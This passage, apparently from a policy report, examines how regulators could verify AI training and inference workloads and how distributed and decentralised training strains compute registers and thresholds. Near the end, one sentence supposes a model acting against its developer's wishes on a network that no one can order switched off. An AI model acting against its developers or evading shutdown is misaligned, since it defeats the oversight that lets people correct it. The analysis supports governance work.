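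A provider can trust these counters when it monitors its tenants, because the tenants don't control the underlying system. A regulator monitoring the provider can't trust them, because the provider's software reads the counters and could misreport them. Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need chips with protected counters.

A separate probe avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for language models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. Power dips because memory speed limits this step, which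 doesn't occur in inference.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything else, rather than learning what training looks like. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was serving a small model and sitting idle. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training inserted into a day of inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

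This approach suits a register well because it tests what the company declared, but it requires an honest and complete recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm stayed on for almost all the time the chip was idle, which makes the mistake easy to notice. If the operator runs some training during the recording, however, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors can't always detect this by testing the monitor on known training, because it may still flag undisguised training while missing hidden training.

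It would also be hard to use on a large scale. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip, but 100,000 chips at that rate would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at the same time. They would also have to install and guard the probes, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that monitoring every data center chip would take millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

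### Accounting for every chip-hour

An inspector can also ask the operator to account for all the time its chips were running. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator records which job each chip was doing, and the inspector checks the record. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

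Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and accounts for 95% of their time. Over a year,

unexplained chip-hours = 100,000 × 8,760 × 0.05 ≈ 44 million.

At 40% of their 16-bit peak, the chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. That is below the American threshold of 10²⁶ but six times the EU's. Accounting for 95% is therefore enough for the American threshold but not for the EU's, and a larger site would have to account for a larger share.

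Counting hours of chip use is the easy part, since cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour and an inspector could put a meter on each server's power supply. Ansari rates billing records as ready to use now, but they cover only customers' use of a provider's chips, not the chips a company runs for itself.

It is harder to show that a declared job really needed the hours the operator assigned to it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check. The inspector can:

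- divide the job's declared operations by the number an efficient chip would perform in an hour
- estimate the operations from power use
- check that the power pattern during those hours matches the declared job, as Kimpson's monitor does.

Estimating a job's chip-hours by dividing its declared operations by an efficient rate could penalize honest but inefficient operators. A job of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization and 1.4 million at 20%. An inspector who assumed 40% would conclude that an operator running at 20% was hiding half its time. Estimates based on power are also unreliable, because the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that total energy use alone puts only a weak limit on the amount of computing done, but that re-running the declared work tightens that limit a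 great deal.

### Re-running a sample

During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model. An inspector can pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training from the first, and check that the result matches the second. For inference, the inspector can rerun some past requests on the declared model and check that it gives the recorded answers.

The inspector needs to repeat only a small fraction of the work. Re-running a thousandth of everything Colossus 2 does would take about 1,500 H100-equivalents. But this requires a cluster that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The developer doesn't want its model to leak, and the inspector doesn't want to use chips that the developer might have rigged. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and operate the machines while the developer monitors what information leaves the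 building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise combines a jointly verified data center with special-purpose hardware at the monitored sites.

Re-running an honestly reported computation may not reproduce its results exactly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Baker and colleagues think developers could make inference exactly repeatable with fairly simple changes, such as saving the random numbers they used and doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. For training, inspectors would probably have to accept small differences, and limited experiments suggest these are smaller than the discrepancies a false record would produce.

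### Recording what goes in and out

Re-running is useful only if the operator can't invent the records afterwards. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that all of a data center's outside traffic must pass through. The gateway calculates a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents but changes if anyone alters them. The inspector keeps the fingerprints while the operator keeps the data.

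Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for examination in a secure facility. The odds of catching a misreported record follow the same formula as a search for missing chips. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one that was misreported.

The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints leave. Someone still has to guard the building against other connections, and the operator has to store all the traffic for as long as the rules require. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

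The gateway records results as they leave the building, but not the computing that produced them. It would not record a model that a company trained and used only inside the building. Taps on the links between servers would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record a sample or analyse the data on the spot.

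| Method | Trust required | Equipment | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | the meter | one or a few fast meters | simulation |
| Built-in chip counters | whoever controls the software | none for a cloud provider, protected chips for a regulator | ready for cooperative providers |
| Probes on chips | the probes, and for Kimpson's monitor the reference recording | a probe for each chip or group of chips | laboratory tests on one chip |
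| Chip-hour accounts | the operator's job records, unless inspectors can check them | electricity meters and cameras | billing data ready, checks still in research |
| Re-running a sample | the checking cluster, by both sides | a small, jointly guarded cluster | limited experiments |
| Traffic fingerprints | the physical guard around the site | a gateway on every outside link | design only |

### Reinforcement learning

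Results from all these methods are harder to interpret when a developer uses reinforcement learning, which mixes inference with training. The same chips can alternate between generating attempts and updating the model, or one group can generate attempts continuously while another updates the model.

Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, 80% of them to generate attempts. A perfect classifier would label 8 × 10²⁵ operations as inference and 2 × 10²⁵ as training, so an official who counted only the training operations would conclude that the run was a fifth of its real size. A company that used the same amount of computing, 80% to serve customers and the rest to fine-tune a model, would produce the same totals.

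It's also unclear how well the detectors would work on such reinforcement learning runs. Kimpson and colleagues designed theirs for training in which all the chips work in step. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, none of them reinforcement learning. The model updates should still leave a trace on the chips that perform them, but that trace could be faint at the site's main meter if most of the building's chips are generating attempts.

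This is easier to handle in an account of chip-hours, because the operator can list generation for training as its own category. That category is difficult to check, however, and re-running is also less effective here. Inspectors can make training records harder to fake by requiring a random order of training data that the developer didn't choose. In reinforcement learning, though, the model produces the data during training, so no one can fix the order in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data instead, but this needs more research.

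Traffic records could help to separate inference for customers from inference for training. A cluster at Biden's threshold might generate 50 million tokens a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that sending each token to a customer as soon as it is ready adds about 200 bytes of packaging. If every token went to a customer, the cluster's outgoing traffic would therefore be about 80 gigabits a second. If the gateway recorded only 5 gigabits a second, either the chips were often idle or most of the output stayed inside the cluster. This would be a rough check, since many models generate long passages of reasoning that customers never receive.

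### Which rules still need the distinction

Some rules don't depend on how chips are used. To enforce a limit on how much computing a company may own, a government only has to find and count the chips. Telling training from inference is useful at a site permitted only to run finished models, because any sign of large-scale parameter updates would be a reason to investigate.

For that kind of site, a government could also limit the hardware instead of trying to classify its work. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text but not the results that chips exchange in training. Such a site could serve customers normally. The limit would keep large parameter updates out of the building, but the site could still contribute to training by generating attempts for reinforcement learning, since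 those are also text.

The distinction is much less useful for rules about what AI can do or what people use it for. Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse for most of the rules they examine, especially as developers use more inference to produce training data. Scher and Thiergart expect that future agreements may have to cover inference or later stages of training directly. Inference already takes a large and growing share of computing, so a law that applied only to hours labelled "training" would leave out much of the work that improves models. Officials would do better to ask for the purpose of each large job and check the answers against the physical evidence.

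### Intrusion and commercial secrecy

A power meter at the site's supply is the least intrusive of these tools, but its readings are still sensitive because they could show a competitor when a company started and stopped a large training run. Fast probes on individual chips carry a greater risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design, so a government could also use its monitoring probes to spy. Both sides would have to inspect the probes, and the operator would want to keep them off the internet.

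Re-running work requires far more sensitive material, including models, training data and users' conversations. Storing the conversations costs very little compared with generating them, but some customers pay for services that promise not to keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing data for short periods, storing random samples, or letting large customers hold their own logs. The checking cluster could also report only whether the records match.

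A national regulator may not need the most intrusive methods for routine oversight, because it can demand internal records, question staff and punish false statements, which a government checking a rival country usually can't do. It could collect chip-hour accounts from every large site, install fast power meters at the biggest ones, and re-run work only when the accounts and readings don't match. Given the false-alarm rates, the regulator has good reason to ask the company for an explanation before sending inspectors.

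Even an accurate reading of the workload doesn't show who is running it. A training run produces the same pattern of power use whether the owner or a tenant runs it, and if several tenants share a building, the main meter combines their power use. To know whose run they had found, officials would need the provider's customer records and separate meters for the tenants' halls.

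## Training across several sites and many owners

Power meters and inspectors cover one building at a time, and Biden's order defined a cluster as machines in a single data center. But a single training run can now use several data centers hundreds of kilometres apart. Groups of strangers have also trained fairly large models by pooling their machines over the internet.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that policymakers should distinguish distributed from decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation runs the whole job across distant sites. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute computing power and nobody controls the whole run. The same technical advances make both easier. A government can ask a company that links its own sites how many chips it has, since it is still one company with a great many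 of them, but there may be no one to ask about a pool of small contributors.

### How DiLoCo works

In conventional training across several sites, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their results after every step. If the model has 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, every exchange involves 140 gigabytes. With a step every 10 seconds, each site needs a connection of about

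140 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 112 gigabits per second.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the sites can exchange results far less often. Their method, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, named for "distributed low-communication" training, works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy for a few hundred steps without contacting the others.
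3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites average these changes and update the shared model, carrying over some of the movement from earlier rounds.
5. Every site takes the updated model, and the process repeats.

Each exchange still involves 140 gigabytes, but if it happens every 100 steps, the sites have 1,000 seconds to complete it. They then need only about 1.1 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business internet connection can provide.

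The copies drift apart between exchanges, which could easily make the resulting model worse. Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight groups of chips that exchanged results every 500 steps. The model scored 15.02 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing. Exchanging results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model in the study had 400 million parameters, and later experiments did find a loss of efficiency. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that dividing a run among eight sites loses about a third of the computing.

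### Sites that don't wait for each other

In the original method, every exchange has to wait for the slowest site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes the wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and sends its changes to a central program, one piece of the model at a time. The program combines whatever arrives within a short grace period and gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner fails, the others keep training, and the failed one catches up when it recovers.

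The team simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system did 88% of the useful work it could have done without failures, compared with 58% for a conventional method that can drop failed chips and continue.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google has also used the method on real sites, to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional synchronization.

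The resulting models, with up to 9 billion parameters, were about as good as conventionally trained ones. These runs were small. Training one 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, as the team did, takes about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works as well at the frontier, though the team found that it compares better with conventional training as models grow.

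Learners in such a run can use different generations of chips, which makes the run harder to describe on a form. The team also tested adding learners partway through, as a company might when machines are idle at night. The machines training a model could therefore change several times a week, while a quarterly report would list what was in each building on one date.

### How large companies link their sites

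A rich company doesn't need DiLoCo, because it can buy faster connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, planned in 2025, that exchanges results after every step. The run uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. 4,800 kilometres of optical fiber connects the sites. About 3.7 million chips perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's training took.

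The model would have 72 trillion parameters and take a step every 4.8 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, an exchange sends about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits between neighbouring sites. Light needs 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network, so with connections of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second,

time per exchange = 0.024 + (1.15 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.22 seconds.

That is less than 5% of the time for a step, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The connections would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the chips more than $150 billion.

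Companies already train this way on a smaller scale. According to *multicluster training*, a technical overview, Google trained Gemini across several sites, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues note that neither company has published the distances between its clusters. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

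Microsoft has gone furthest publicly, announcing in November 2025 that it had connected its new data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work together on single training jobs. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles apart, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the distance to the availability of land and power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that." Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the network also reaches the company's older AI supercomputers, and that Microsoft laid more than 120,000 miles of new fiber in a year.

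Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. A network of sites has more ways to fail, needs more complicated software, and requires permits from several states. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that might need more communication. But electricity companies often hesitate to promise one customer several gigawatts, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over four and a half years. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to use several sites once they need more than about 10 gigawatts.

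Every site in Epoch AI's plan would still be on the register. The smallest has 300 megawatts, enough for about 350,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or seven times Biden's threshold on an 8-bit count. But an official who read the reports one at a time would see 23 separate clusters and could badly underestimate the largest training run their owner could carry out.

### When several sites are one cluster

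Biden's order could define a cluster by location and networking speed because a large training run needed very fast links between all its chips. With DiLoCo, the chips within each site still need fast links, but the links between sites can be slower.

Even Microsoft's dedicated network is hard to classify. It can carry up to 400 terabits per second in total, according to *multicluster training*. Shared among 300,000 chips, that is about 1.3 gigabits per second each, compared with 800 inside one of Microsoft's new Fairwater data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule set a minimum of 300 gigabits per second but didn't specify how to measure it, so the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites could have counted as one cluster based on total capacity or two based on capacity per chip.

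| Rule | Two sites on a very fast dedicated network | Two sites using DiLoCo at 1.1 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | separate | separate |
| Bureau's proposed rule, 2024 | depends on how one measures speed | separate |
| November 2026 rule on chip exports | probably together | unclear |
| Total capacity by owner | together | together |

An inspector can find a dedicated cable, but two sites that use DiLoCo may have only ordinary internet connections, which almost every data center has. The test in the November export rule is whether sites work as one system, and for these two that would depend on how the owner was using the connections.

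Physical monitoring with a power meter wouldn't show whether two sites were training the same model either. The meter could still detect training at each site, because the chips inside a site still work in step and give its power use a rhythm. That rhythm may be fainter at Microsoft's new sites, which smooth their power use with extra computing work, power limits on the chips and energy storage.

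### Adding up capacity by owner

The simplest remedy is to have each company add up all its AI chips, wherever they are, and report if the total exceeds a threshold. No one would then have to decide which machines form a cluster. Suppose a cloud company has ten sites with 40,000 H100-equivalents each. Biden's threshold is 50,500 on an 8-bit count, so a site-by-site rule would require no reports, even though the company's total is nearly eight times the threshold.

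A total also gives officials an upper limit on what the company could have trained, however it divides a run among its sites. DiLoCo makes better use of distant chips but doesn't add chips, and the limit would hold for later training methods too.

Regulators could manage the work, because five companies held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. All the other owners together had about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 91 of them to have 50,500 each, so a threshold at that level would have applied to fewer than 100 owners worldwide. If the shares have stayed the same while total capacity has more than tripled, the maximum is now about 300. The real number is probably much lower, because some of those other owners are very large.

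Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* similarly argues that a government could track the chip purchases of the few large owners even if they spread the chips over many data centers. Transformer also doubts that anyone could build large data centers in secret, since each part of a divided cluster would still be too big to hide. This is convincing for sites of hundreds of megawatts, but less so for small ones, which even Epoch AI's researchers have trouble finding.

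The law would have to define an owner carefully, because a company can put each data center in a separate subsidiary, and several investors can jointly own a single data center. The rule would need to add together all the computing capacity under the same control, including capacity held by foreign subsidiaries. Governments could exchange totals, but these would omit data from any country that didn't take part.

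Adding up chips by owner also misses developers that rent from several owners. OpenAI could in principle use Oracle's site in Abilene and Microsoft's in Atlanta for the same run, and neither owner's total would cover the whole run. Officials would also need a total for each user, and Transformer suggests a government programme for cloud companies to share the necessary records. The two totals should stay separate, because adding Oracle's report as an owner to OpenAI's as a user would count the same chips twice.

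For companies such as Google, the upper limit is loose because their AI labs use only part of their capacity. A regulator could also ask for the largest number of chips that the company's software can assign to one training job and a list of the sites it can combine. Companies that train across several sites must already know this to schedule the work. They would have to update the answer fairly often. Microsoft, for example, designed its network to move work among sites as demand changes.

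### Covenant-72B

A total by owner doesn't help much when the machines have many owners. The best example so far is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text using machines that anyone with suitable hardware could contribute. At the usual six operations per parameter per token,

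6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 per update. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so a typical update used about 135 chips, or roughly 340 H100-equivalents. Some participants contributed more than eight chips.

The project used a method related to DiLoCo. Participants trained on their own for about 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results over ordinary internet connections. Each participant sent only its largest changes, at very low precision, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This cut the data sent by a factor of more than 146, and the chips spent about 94.5% of the time training.

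Since anyone could join, the organisers also had to guard against people who contributed nothing useful or copied others. A validator program scored participants' changes by testing whether they improved the model's predictions, chose which changes to include, and used the scores to decide rewards. The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing to AI tasks.

The resulting model was respectable by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. The comparison is imperfect because the models were trained on different data, but it shows that pooling machines over the internet didn't ruin the model.

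The table compares the run with others and with the legal thresholds.

| Run or threshold | Operations | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, an earlier pooled run | 6 × 10²² | about 1/8 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 40 |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | about 210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000 |
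| Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run | 5 × 10²⁸ | about 100,000 |

Colossus 2 could do all of Covenant-72B's training in about 13 minutes, at 40% of its 16-bit peak.

The project was also less decentralised than its description suggests. Covenant AI organised it, a single validation system determined which participants' work counted, and participants exchanged their results through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare. A government with questions about the run would have known whom to contact. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training project had yet become fully decentralised, although some aim to.

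Many of the machines were probably in commercial data centers too, since few people have eight B200s at home. If a participant rented them, the cloud provider would report the chips but might not know that 16 other participants were training the same model.

A public blockchain gives officials some information that a private data center doesn't. Lidin and colleagues counted the project's participants from blockchain records, and anyone else could do the same. But the records list account numbers, which can change hands, instead of names, so officials could see roughly how large the project was but not who owned the machines.

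### How far pooled training could grow

Epoch AI found that the largest pooled runs grew by a factor of 600,000 between 2020 and late 2025, or about 20 times a year. The largest frontier runs grew about five times a year. If both trends continued, the roughly 1,000-fold gap between the two would shrink by a factor of four each year and close around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI doesn't expect pooled runs to catch up this decade, and has doubts about how long they can keep growing so fast. The early runs were tiny, so fast growth was easy in the first few years. Covenant-72B falls within the range that Epoch AI had already given for the largest pooled runs, so it isn't evidence of another jump.

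Slow connections probably won't prevent developers from training large models across many sites. Conventional training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. But Epoch AI judges that developers could combine existing ways of reducing the traffic to train much larger models across sites than they have so far. Training this way would be less efficient, and a simple extrapolation suggests that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a conventional one to produce an equally good model.

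Finding enough machines looks harder. Epoch AI compares AI pools with two earlier networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, a pool could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, as many as GPT-4's training took. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training use chips very differently, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment and buildings. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times as many as Grok 4 took.

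Bitcoin grew that large because it pays its participants. AI pools would need a similar way to make money, but most have given their models away. Startups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. Anthropic spent more than that on computing in two days in the third quarter of 2026.

If pooled runs kept growing 20-fold each year from the size of Covenant-72B, one would pass the EU's training threshold in about a year and California's in less than two. A pool could therefore produce a model that carries legal duties long before it could compete with the leading companies, and officials would have to decide who had developed it.

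The shift towards reinforcement learning helps such projects, because participants can generate attempts at tasks separately and send back only text. For INTELLECT-2, the startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. Generating them took four times as much computing as the training. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the finished model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though the decentralised method may not be the cause.

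### Marketplaces and personal devices

Bittensor is one of several markets where people can offer computing power to strangers. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents the company's Psyche network as a way to use the "enormous amounts of computing power" that sit idle. It argues that without such networks a few corporations decide how AI develops, and it describes Psyche as resistant to censorship. Supporters value this resistance, but it could make the network harder to regulate.

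A company that runs a marketplace could have much the same duties as a cloud provider. It matches buyers with sellers and usually handles the payments, so it could identify large customers and report how much they rent. If the marketplace is only software that its users run together, a government has no company to impose these duties on, but it could still require large sellers to report their own machines.

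Personal computers are harder to cover, but they have much less capacity. A million standard laptops have a combined peak of about 10¹⁸ operations per second, 1% of Biden's threshold for a single cluster. Gaming computers are much faster, and Kryś and colleagues note that nobody has a precise estimate of how much computing people could pool from them. But most of these machines are busy with something else or switched off for part of the day, and they have little memory for a large model.

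Small owners can run finished models more easily than they can train new ones. In October 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described how to run "frontier-class" models on eight of its small desktop machines linked together. Few hardware registers would include such a setup, and most governments would have no reason to want it registered. Eight such machines can serve a handful of people or run a few agents. Running millions of copies would take far more hardware, most of which belongs to large owners.

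The machines in a typical Covenant-72B update had about 0.003% as much capacity as the five largest owners. Even if pools grew a thousandfold while those owners added nothing, the pools would have only about 3% as much. A register of large owners would therefore cover most of the world's AI capacity, even though it would miss almost all pooled computing.

### The risks for oversight

Kryś and colleagues identify several ways the new methods could weaken oversight. They say low-communication training makes it much more feasible to split a run among cloud providers and stay below a threshold, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They also think progress on customer identification is too slow.

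Pools could also spread dangerous abilities to more people, especially if companies stop publishing the parameters of their best models. If someone is misusing a model, or the model has begun to act against its developer's wishes, a government can order a data center to switch off the machines running it. A fully decentralised network would have no central operator to receive such an order, and if some participants left, others could replace them.

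Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that governments should suppress these projects. Pools could let people train models on private data, such as medical or vehicle records, without handing it to a central company, and could reduce the power of the few companies that lead AI development. If pools stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve in the meantime, governments may not need to intervene.

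They also argue that the amount of computing a developer has will continue to matter. The new methods let developers use scattered machines but don't reduce the total computing they need, and the largest companies can adopt any method that works. Ansari is more pessimistic and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. That would be a serious problem for rules that depend on spotting one enormous building, but less serious for a register of owners, because a company that spreads a million chips over 20 sites still has to buy them.

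Training spread across several sites poses the greatest risk to rules that try to keep everyone, including small groups, from training a model above a certain size. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds through simulation that developers could split large training runs among sites that each fall below proposed reporting thresholds, though at a higher cost. He therefore recommends that thresholds count memory as well as computing speed.

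*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if a memory limit weren't enough. They could monitor smaller sites, which would mean tracking many more small owners. They could have internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled developer might avoid detection. They could also assign the search to intelligence agencies. Chip registers and rewards for whistleblowers would be less intrusive than watching internet traffic.

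How far a government should go depends on what it is trying to prevent. Under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, a single hidden run could be a disaster, and each Covenant-72B participant would have exceeded the proposed limit of 16 H100s. A country that only wants to know who could build the most capable systems has much less to fear from pools a thousand times smaller than the frontier. It could require the organisers of large pools to report their total capacity, and review the reporting threshold each year as the pools grow.
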